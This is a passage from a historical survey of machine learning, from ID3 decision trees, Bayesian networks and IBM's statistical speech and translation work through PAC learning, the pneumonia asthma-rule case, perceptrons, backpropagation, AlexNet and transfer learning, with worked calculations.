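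Outsiders could examine only parts of the system. Cycorp released a subset, OpenCyc, in the early 2000s and withdrew it in 2017, and the version for researchers became unavailable about two years later. Researchers had meanwhile built a public test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, from pairs of sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Lenat often cited such sentences as proof that programs needed common sense, but Liu found no published score for Cyc on the test.

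## Learning from data with hand-chosen features, 1980–2011

While Lenat's team entered knowledge by hand, other researchers tried to ask less of experts. An expert who cannot state rules can usually still classify a case, and many organisations already had files of old cases with known outcomes. From about 1980, researchers built more and more programs that derived rules or probabilities from such cases, and by the end of the 1990s these methods had displaced hand-written knowledge in most AI research.

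### Decision trees

In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) estimated that interviewing an expert typically produced a few rules per working day, while a complex system might need hundreds or thousands. His program ID3 derived its rules from examples and arranged them as a decision tree, in which each branching point tests one property of a case and each end point gives a class.

His illustration uses 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some activity and five not. Each has four recorded properties: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. To choose the first test, ID3 measures how mixed a group of p suitable and n unsuitable mornings is:

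I(p, n) = −[p/(p+n)] log₂[p/(p+n)] − [n/(p+n)] log₂[n/(p+n)]

The result is 0 for a group of one class, 1 for an even mixture, and 0.940 for the 14 mornings. Sorting them by outlook gives three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | I(p, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average, weighted by the size of each group, is 0.694, so testing the outlook reduces the mixture by 0.246. Humidity reduces it by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029. ID3 therefore tests the outlook first and then repeats the calculation within each group. The finished tree is equivalent to three rules:

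- An overcast morning is suitable.
- A sunny morning is suitable if the humidity is normal.
- A rainy morning is suitable if there is no wind.

Nobody wrote these rules, but anyone can read them and trace a wrong answer to one of them, as with an expert system.

A tree can also fit chance errors in its examples. If somebody mislabels one overcast morning as unsuitable, the smallest tree that fits all 14 examples grows from eight nodes to 12. Quinlan added a statistical test so that the program branched on a property only if its apparent usefulness was very unlikely to be due to chance. He tried this on 551 chess positions described by 39 yes-or-no properties. When he replaced 5% of the class labels with random ones, the tree misclassified 2.6% of cases. When he instead replaced 5% of every property's values with random ones, it misclassified 11.9%.

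Quinlan also found that, at high noise levels, a tree built from clean examples did worse on noisy cases than a tree built from equally noisy examples. Cleaning the training data can therefore be a mistake if the tree will be used on data as noisy as the original examples.

People still had to choose the properties. In another of Quinlan's chess tasks, 49 yes-or-no properties reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 distinct descriptions. Trees trained on a fifth of these classified over 84% of the rest correctly, but people had already done much of the work by designing the descriptions. A tree cannot separate two positions that have the same description but different outcomes.

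### Bayesian networks

Many decisions need a degree of confidence as well as a predicted class. MYCIN's certainty factors had supplied one, but by a method inconsistent with probability theory. The usual objection to using actual probabilities was that there were too many of them, since a complete table for 30 yes-or-no statements has over a billion entries.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the difficulty could not be fundamental, since people reason quickly from uncertain information. Nilsson writes in *Questions and Answers* that Pearl looked for the right simplifying assumptions and concluded that the most important was conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. A Bayesian network records these assumptions as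 a diagram, usually with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a small table of its probabilities, which depend only on the items with arrows pointing to it.

*The Certainty Factor Model* gives an example. Mr Holmes's neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, each telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set it off, so he turns on the radio. His network needs 12 numbers, compared with 63 for a complete table of the six statements:

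- A burglary has a probability of 0.0001 and an earthquake 0.0003.
- The alarm rings with probability 0.95 after a burglary alone, 0.2 after an earthquake alone, 0.96 after both and 0.01 after neither.
- Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm is ringing and 0.4 if it is not (he likes practical jokes). For Mrs Gibbons the figures are 0.4 and 0.04.
- The radio reports an earthquake with probability 0.9 if there was one and 0.0002 if there was not.

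To find the probability of one complete story, such as a burglary with no earthquake, an alarm and two calls but no radio report, one multiplies the matching entries. Adding up all the stories that fit what Holmes knows gives these results:

| What Holmes knows | Probability that the alarm rang | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Both neighbours called | 17% | 0.16% |
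| Both called, and the radio reported an earthquake | 73% | 0.06% |

The radio report of an earthquake makes the alarm more likely and the burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Certainty factors instead make the burglary more likely. With rules leading from the report to an earthquake, from an earthquake to an alarm and from an alarm to a burglary, the certainty factor for a burglary rises from 0.94 to about 0.99. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries does not solve the problem, because the rule would also apply when nobody had called, and the report would then be irrelevant to whether there was a burglary.

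The direction of the arrows also makes the network easier to maintain. Doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how often the symptom indicates the disease. The first figure is fairly stable, while the second depends on how common that disease and others are. If burglaries become more frequent, Holmes changes one number. But adding a new cause of the alarm means revising the alarm's whole table, which doubles in size with every yes-or-no cause.

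The calculation guarantees that the probabilities are consistent with one another, but they will still be wrong if the tables or the arrows are wrong. Experts can supply the tables, or a program can estimate them by counting cases. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, which used probability and decision theory to help pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases. The Bayesian junk-mail filter was a very simple network, with an arrow from "junk" to each feature and tables estimated entirely from counts.

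The introduction to Pearl's *Engines of Evidence* claims that Bayesian networks completely overshadowed rule-based AI within a few years. That may be fair for research on reasoning under uncertainty, but companies kept using business rules.

### Speech and translation at IBM

Speech recognition was an early success for learning from data. From the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated it as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy signal. Given a recording A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

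P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which the program estimates from recordings with transcripts. The second is the probability that someone would say those words, which it estimates from ordinary text. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so the first factor cannot separate them, but the second strongly favours "two tickets".

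To estimate P(W), the IBM group counted how often each word followed each pair of words. This method ignores grammar and meaning and considers only the previous two words. Even so, a vocabulary of 20,000 words has eight trillion possible three-word sequences, and most of the acceptable ones never occur in the training text. A simple count would give them a probability of zero, so the program could never recognise them. The group therefore combined the three-word counts with counts of pairs and single words, so that every sequence kept some probability.

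In the late 1980s, members of the group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the recording and an English one in place of the words. They trained their system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages. The sentences were paired, but nobody had marked which words corresponded, so the program worked this out by repeated estimation.

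The program might be given two pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first it attributes each French word equally to the two English words beside it. Since "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, the first round of counting makes "la" the most likely translation of "the". This makes "maison" a less likely translation of "the" than of "house", so on the second round the program attributes "maison" two-thirds to "house" and one-third to "the". Further rounds strengthen the correct pairing. No one had to write a dictionary or a grammar, and the system could improve with more text.

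### What the speech recogniser measured

The speech programs did not learn from raw sound. A digital recording might contain 16,000 numbers per second, and engineers designed a way to reduce it to features before any learning began. A typical method from the 1980s and 1990s had these steps:

1. Every hundredth of a second, take a slice of sound about 25 thousandths of a second long.
2. Measure the energy in some 20 to 40 bands of frequency, narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing.
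3. Take logarithms, since people judge loudness by ratios.
4. Summarise the pattern across the bands in about 13 numbers that keep its broad shape and drop fine detail.
5. Add how fast each number is changing, and how fast that change is itself changing, for a total of 39.

Each step relied on knowledge of speech or hearing. The fine detail dropped in the fourth step includes most of the information about the pitch of the voice. Dropping it is useful for English, because a word should look much the same whether a man or a child says it. In Mandarin, however, pitch can distinguish one word from another. Training could not recover what the features had left out, so engineers working on Mandarin often added separate measurements of pitch.

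### Support vector machines

In the 1990s, Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs developed the support vector machine, which became one of the most widely used learning methods of the following decade. It treats each case as a point whose coordinates are its features, and separates two classes by the boundary with the widest gap on either side. If yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of case xᵢ, the program finds the weights w and the number b that minimise

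½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every case

The gap has a width of 2/‖w‖, so small weights mean a wide gap. Only the cases on its edges, the support vectors, determine the boundary. Because real classes usually overlap, a common variant allows some cases to fall on the wrong side, with a penalty.

A straight boundary often cannot separate two classes. For example, no single cut-off separates a class with the values −1 and 1 from a class with the values −3 and 3. If the square of each value, x², is added as a second feature, it equals 1 for the first class and 9 for the second, and the straight line x² = 5 separates them with the widest gap. With thousands of features, there would be millions of squares and products of pairs of features. Support vector machines avoid listing them by using a kernel, a function that calculates from the original features how similar two cases would be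 if all the squares and products were included.

Support vector machines were attractive partly because training them means minimizing a function with a single lowest value, which a program can find from any starting point, whereas two neural networks of the time could end up with different errors if their initial weights differed. But people still had to choose the kernel and the original features. The machine's output is a score that shows which side of the boundary a case lies on and how far away it is. A user who wants calibrated confidence has to fit a further formula to convert that score into a probability.

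### Shared test sets

Researchers needed a way to compare the results of these methods. From the mid-1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA funded several groups to work on the same speech tasks and take the same tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called the National Bureau of Standards, ran the tests. Each group received the same training recordings. At a fixed time it received new recordings without transcripts and returned its program's output, which NIST scored by a published method. Early tests used spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tests used newspaper articles read aloud and telephone conversations.

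The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words the program substituted, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "show me flights to Boston" and the program writes "show flights to Austin", it has left out one word and substituted another. The missing "me" counts as much as the wrong city, so the error rate is two in five, or 40%.

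This arrangement probably did as much as any algorithm to establish learning from data. Research groups could no longer rely on a well-chosen demonstration, and funders could compare this year's results with last year's. Statistical methods also suited the contest, because researchers could retrain a model on new recordings and see within days whether a change had helped.

A measured error rate is itself uncertain. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 test cases. The measured rate p is 0.05, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

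√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.0069

About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. The result is 5% plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand sentences from ten speakers provide less information than a thousand sentences from a thousand speakers, because a program that handles one accent poorly will fail on many sentences from the same speaker.

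Competition creates another bias. If 20 programs all have a true error rate of 5% and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will on average have an error rate of about 3.7% on a test of 1,000 cases. Its builders would probably see that as progress. Using new test data for each round limits this bias, but once a test set is public, researchers can keep adjusting their programs until they do well on it.

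### A guarantee from examples

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked what a program could be guaranteed to learn in a practical amount of time, whereas a test measures one finished program. He was particularly interested in skills that people have but cannot describe, such as recognising a table. He represented concepts in simple propositional logic, partly because expert systems such as DENDRAL and MYCIN had used essentially nothing more powerful.

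In Valiant's framework, the learner receives random examples. Some kinds may be far more common than others, and the learner does not know the frequencies. It cannot be expected to find a perfect rule, because it may never see a rare kind of example. Nor can it be expected to succeed every time, because the examples may happen to be unrepresentative. Valiant therefore asked only for a rule that is, in the phrase researchers later used, "probably approximately correct."

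He illustrated this with an urn containing ten types of marbles in unknown proportions. Someone wants to draw a sample that includes every type, except perhaps some that together make up less than 1% of the urn. His formula shows that about 2,920 marbles are enough for a 99% chance of success, whatever the proportions.

A closely related result applies to any finite set H of possible rules, provided that at least one of them is perfectly correct. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable risk of an unlucky sample. If a rule is wrong on more than a share ε of cases, the chance that it gets m random examples right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

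m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no properties and each rule specifies which of them a case must have. There are 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 examples. With at least 99% probability, any rule that fits all 370 will be wrong on no more than 5% of future cases.

Doubling the number of possible rules requires only about 14 more examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. Halving the permitted error rate doubles the number of examples needed. The formula also gives a reason to prefer simple rules: there are fewer of them, so a bad one is less likely to fit by luck. Quinlan cited similar results in support of small decision trees.

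If no rule in the set is perfect, a standard version of the argument requires about 3,800 examples to keep every rule's error rate on them within five percentage points of its true rate. Some sets of rules are infinite, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues analysed such sets with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. This dimension is three for straight lines on a flat surface.

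The guarantee depends on future cases coming from the same source as the examples, with the same frequencies. Valiant's mathematics allows any frequencies, as long as they don't change. A test set depends on the same condition, which can easily fail, as it did with NIST's collections of handwritten digits. NIST had intended one collection, written by Census Bureau staff, for training and another, written by high-school students, for testing, but the students' digits were much harder to read. Yann LeCun and colleagues later mixed the two to make MNIST, one of the best-known test sets in the field. Mixing made the training and test data match each other, but not necessarily the handwriting that a bank or post office would receive.

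Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate, so the answer in a particular case may still be wrong. A 5% error rate could be spread evenly, or the program could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The guarantee also does not cover the reason for an answer, since any rule that fits the examples is acceptable.

Valiant also expected the range of learnable concepts to be limited. If a cipher is secure against someone who can obtain the encrypted form of any message, no practical program can learn that cipher from examples. He thought people might have to teach complicated concepts in stages by choosing and naming simpler ones first, "in the manner of a programmer". Engineers who designed features for speech did something similar.

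### The asthma rule

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how a program can do well on its test set for a dangerous reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

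Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, and it arose because doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for these patients. They usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The data recorded deaths after this care, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen without it. If the hospital had relied on the rule, it might have sent these patients home.

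Ordinary testing would not have revealed the mistake, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so rating asthma as low risk made the predictions more accurate. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The researchers found the problem because someone could read the rule that asthma lowered risk and see that it made no medical sense. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected the network by, for example, removing the asthma feature or retraining it without asthma patients, but they decided not to use it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care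 and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing the negative weight for asthma to zero or a positive number.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that was more flexible but still readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

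log odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + contributions from ten pairs

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a large collection of decision trees. Part of the improvement came from letting the program find the shape of each curve. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges by hand for logistic regression, and using those ranges in the new model lowered its score by about 0.01.

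The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had been treated earlier and more intensively. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently recorded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

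A doctor can repair the model by deleting or redrawing a curve. But the doctor has to judge how high the corrected risk should be, much as MYCIN's experts supplied certainty factors, because the data include no comparable group of untreated asthma patients. Deleting the asthma curve may not be enough if related features, such as chronic lung disease, capture part of the same effect.

Readability has limits too. A reader can inspect all 56 contributions in the pneumonia model, but not all those in a second model that Caruana and colleagues built, which used 3,956 features to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. For that model they showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. These can help explain the predictions for those patients, but a reader could easily miss a dangerous pattern that affects others.

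### Changing one input

Learned systems also need maintenance after they pass their tests. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that such systems are quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the future work that a quick solution creates. Their main principle was that changing any part of a learned system changes the rest of it ("Changing Anything Changes Everything").

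An invented addition to the pneumonia example illustrates their point. Suppose that wheezing and an inhaler prescription nearly always occur together in hospital records, and that the pair should add two points to a patient's risk score. Training might give each a weight of one. If a new record system stops filling in the inhaler field, every patient who has both loses a point, even though the model hasn't changed. If engineers then retrain the model without that field, the weight for wheezing rises to two. Anyone who relied on the old weight, or on a cut-off chosen for the old scores, has to check it again.

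XCON's rules also interacted, but editing one rule left the text of the others unchanged. Retraining a learned model can change every number in it at once. The Bayesian junk-mail filter is a partial exception because each weight comes from a separate count. Removing one feature leaves the other weights unchanged, although it may still change the filter's decisions.

Even correcting an input can make a model worse. If the input has always been too high, training will have compensated for it, and fixing it makes the predictions wrong. Sculley and colleagues also described how a model may come to depend on an input that nobody needs. For example, a shop might keep both old and new product numbers while it switches systems. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still used them.

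A model can also affect its own future training data. A program that chooses which products to show customers later learns from their clicks on those products and gets no information about the ones it left out.

The paper does not measure how common or expensive these problems are, so its evidence is weaker than the maintenance figures for XCON. It recommends continuing to check systems in use, because tests before release cannot detect later changes in the world. One simple check compares how often the system predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs. A sudden difference suggests something has changed, but a program that ignored its inputs and always predicted the average would pass. The check also requires the true outcomes, which for a pneumonia model are known only after the hospital has decided whom to send home.

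## Networks that learn their own features, 1958–2017

A decision tree or a support vector machine can use only the properties that people give it. Research on neural networks is older than either method, but the first well-known network had the same limit.

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published a design for a learning machine that he called the perceptron. The version he built, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors with largely random wiring to 512 "association units", each of which switched on for certain patterns of light. These units supplied the features x₁, …, xₙ. An output unit switched on if their weighted total exceeded a threshold θ:

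w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

The perceptron changed its weights only when its output was wrong. It raised the weights of all the active features a little if the output should have been on, and lowered them if it should have been off. Rosenblatt's group proved that if any set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. But the rule changed only the weights leading to the output, not the wiring from the sensors to the association units, so the perceptron learned how much each feature should count but could not learn new features.

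### The exclusive-or problem

For some simple tasks, no correct set of weights exists. Take a stairway light with one switch at the bottom (x) and one at the top (y), each either up (1) or down (0). The light is on if exactly one switch is up, a relation that logicians call exclusive-or. A single unit that works directly from x and y would have to meet four conditions:

- Both down, light off: 0 ≤ θ
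- Only x up, light on: w₁ > θ
- Only y up, light on: w₂ > θ
- Both up, light off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The two conditions for "on" add up to w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ, which contradicts the condition for both switches up.

Two hidden units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. One fires when x + y exceeds 0.5, the other when it exceeds 1.5, and the output is the first minus the second.

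| x | y | Fires above 0.5 | Fires above 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden units produce the same values for the two cases in which the light is on, so a single weighted sum can separate these from the rest. This is about the simplest useful intermediate representation. An engineer who knows the answer can set the weights by hand, or supply the product xy as an extra feature, since x + y − 2xy also gives the right output. It was harder to get a machine to find such features for itself.

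### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines with two stages. Each unit in the first stage can compute anything from the points it is connected to, but those points are only a limited part of the picture. The second stage adds up the units' weighted outputs. Such a machine can easily detect some properties, such as convexity. A figure is not convex if it contains two points but not every point on the line between them, so units that check three points each are enough to test for convexity.

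Such a machine can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit covers only a small area. A figure with three long parallel bars shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other down.

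The figure is connected only when exactly one link is down, so this is the exclusive-or problem with links in place of switches. When both links are up, the total must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left link down must raise the total above the threshold, and only the units near the left end can cause that increase. The same holds for the right link and the units near the right end. When both links are down, both increases occur and the total is higher still, so the machine classifies a figure in two pieces as connected.

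Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for units limited in the number of points they use rather than the area they cover. They also showed that deciding whether a picture has an odd number of black points requires at least one unit connected to every point.

Minsky and Papert's theorems concern one layer of learned weights on top of fixed, limited units, so they don't support the conclusion many people drew, that neural networks were a dead end. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that larger networks of threshold units could compute any logical function. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, given that in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the extra layers.

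In 1996 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the usual reading of the book became official because symbolic AI was then establishing itself, with its own funding and authority. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had given him a part in a "romantic story".

### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule works because the training examples specify what the output unit should have done, but they don't specify this for hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised a way to train hidden units without that information. Paul Werbos had explored the idea earlier, and David Parker and Yann LeCun had each found a version independently.

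The method needs units that respond smoothly. With an on-off threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so there is no slope to follow. Rumelhart and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the unit's total input. Its slope is y(1 − y). They defined the total error as half the sum of (y − d)² over the output units, where d is the desired output. For each example, the training program then works backwards:

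1. For each output unit, it multiplies y − d by y(1 − y). The result, δ, is how fast the error changes as that unit's input rises.
2. For each hidden unit in the layer below, it takes the δ of every unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the products.
3. It multiplies this sum by the hidden unit's own y(1 − y), which gives the hidden unit a δ, and then moves down another layer.
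4. The slope for any weight is the δ of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from.

Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 and feeds two output units, with weights of 2 and −1. Both output units produce 0.5, but the first should produce 1 and the second 0. Their δs are −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The sum for the hidden unit is (−0.125 × 2) + (0.125 × −1) = −0.375, so a higher output from it would improve both answers. Multiplying by its own slope of 0.25 gives a δ of about −0.094. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight from every active input to this unit and does not change the weights from inputs at zero.

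The weights have to start as small random numbers. If two hidden units began with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other.

One test was to decide whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows, a network with two hidden units had learned to do this. Each hidden unit had weights in the ratio 1:2:4 on one side of the centre, and weights of the same sizes but opposite sign in the mirror-image positions. The weighted inputs therefore added up to zero for symmetrical rows and for no others.

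### The family trees

A larger test used two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and family trees of identical shape. The network received a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to switch on the output unit for each person who fit, which in this case meant both of Colin's aunts. There were 104 such facts. After Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of them, in 1,500 passes, it answered the other four correctly.

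Memorising which people occur together would not have been enough to answer the held-out questions. Hinton pointed out in *Learning distributed representations of concepts*, a companion paper from the same year, that the person in each held-out question had been paired in training only with people other than the right answer. But four successes out of four are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true failure rate of about 50%.

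Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. The input units fed a group of six hidden units. After training, the weights showed that the hidden units had learned features nobody had defined: one mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Most units other than the nationality unit ignored that distinction, so each English person had nearly the same representation as the corresponding Italian, and facts about one family helped the network to answer questions about the other.

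Two choices by the researchers made the result easier to interpret. They used identical trees, which gave the network an obvious structure to exploit, and they shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change so that only useful weights would stay large. The experiment showed that useful features can form in this way, but it didn't explain why.

### Why it took another 25 years

A 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that eventually won most researchers over, begins by acknowledging that backpropagation at first disappointed its promoters. In a foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) recalls that neural network research "died again" and reappeared two decades later as deep learning.

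Some groups carried on, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network that read handwritten postcodes. Each unit in such a network takes input from one small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A unit connected to every number in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 weights, while a filter 11 pixels square needs only 363. Many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so that a feature's exact position matters less.

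*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) attributes the later revival to training sets with millions of labelled examples, fast graphics processors, and better ways to stop a large network from memorising its training data.

In one experiment, a modern convolutional network was trained from scratch on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories, using 30 pictures per category. It classified 46.5% of the test pictures correctly, while a system with hand-designed features had reached 84.3%. The network reached 86.5% when the first seven of its eight layers were trained on 1.3 million other pictures and only the last layer learned from Caltech-101. Researchers with only a few thousand labelled pictures, as most had in the 1990s, were right to prefer hand-designed features.

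Computing power mattered too. Their network took about 12 days to train on one graphics processor. A typical computer of 1986 was very roughly a million times slower, so the same training would have taken tens of thousands of years.

Deep networks were also hard to train because the corrections shrank as they passed back through the layers, a problem support vector machines did not have. The slope of the S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the correction by this slope once per layer. After seven layers the correction may be 4⁷, or about 16,000, times smaller, unless large weights make up for it. The function max(0, x), which replaced the S-shaped curve in most later networks, has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is active.

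### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by people, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest. The 2012 contest used about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes for training and 100,000 images for testing. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with hand-designed features. On a test this large, chance would account for only a small fraction of a percentage point of that difference.

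The winning entry averaged seven networks, some of which had also trained on older ImageNet pictures. An average of five networks trained without the extra pictures had an error rate of 16.4%. A single network had an error rate of 18.2% on a separate set of images, so most of the improvement did not depend on averaging or extra data.

The network, now called AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports 60 million weights, about 46 for every training image, so the network was in danger of memorising the images. To reduce this risk, the researchers added shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

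### What the layers responded to

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what such a network had learned. They picked one feature in one layer, found the images that activated it most strongly, and set every other activation in the layer to zero. They then ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels, to produce a picture of the parts of each image that had activated the feature. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so they recorded these positions during the forward pass and used them to put the values back during the reverse pass.

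They also tested how useful each layer was for a different task by training a simple classifier on its features to sort the Caltech-101 pictures.

| Layer | What excited its features | Accuracy on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and patches of colour | 44.8% |
| 2 | Corners, and edges combined with colours | 66.2% |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, and printed text | 72.3% |
| 4 | Dogs' faces, birds' legs | 76.6% |
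| 5 | Whole objects in varying positions, such as keyboards and dogs | 86.2% |

The contest's labels described whole images, so the network had no labels for parts such as legs or faces. It also learned a feature in layer 5 that nobody had specified. The images that activated this feature most strongly appeared to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

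Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across images to find out which parts affected the network's answer. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the answer stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in layer 5 responded to lettering, but the answer depended most on a wheel, so explaining the answer by the strongest feature would have been wrong.

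These pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer had many filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between, and that its second layer contained distortions because the filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus therefore made the filters smaller and moved them two pixels at a time. After retraining, the error rate of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

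*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting the method's results is subjective, since it usually rests on what the researchers think they see. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that the method's reconstructions from higher layers were not sharp or recognisable in a network without max pooling, and proposed a different technique for such networks.

### Moving layers to a new task

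The Caltech results suggest that learned features are useful beyond the task that produced them. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured this layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied and froze the first few layers of network A, added layers with random weights to complete the network, and trained only the added layers on B. If the new network performed as well as the original B network, the frozen features were general enough to serve both tasks.

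Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. The first layers of such networks learn similar filters for edges, stripes and blobs of colour whatever the task, so researchers who find anything else suspect a bug. Accuracy fell slightly when the copied layers included layer 3, and fell more when they included layer 4 or above.

Reusing a trained network's first layers can reduce accuracy even when their features suit the task. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first layers of a network trained on task B and retrained the rest on the same task. Accuracy still fell when the split was in the middle of the network, especially after layer 4 or 5. Units in neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another during the original training, and retraining the upper layers alone did not recover an equally good arrangement. This effect accounted for most of the loss in the middle of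 the network, while the greater specialisation of later features accounted for most of it in layers 6 and 7.

Keeping half of a network and retraining the other half on the same data made the network perform worse, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to repair a network one part at a time. In a rule base, by contrast, an engineer can keep one group of rules and rewrite another without hidden obstacles to restoring the old behaviour.

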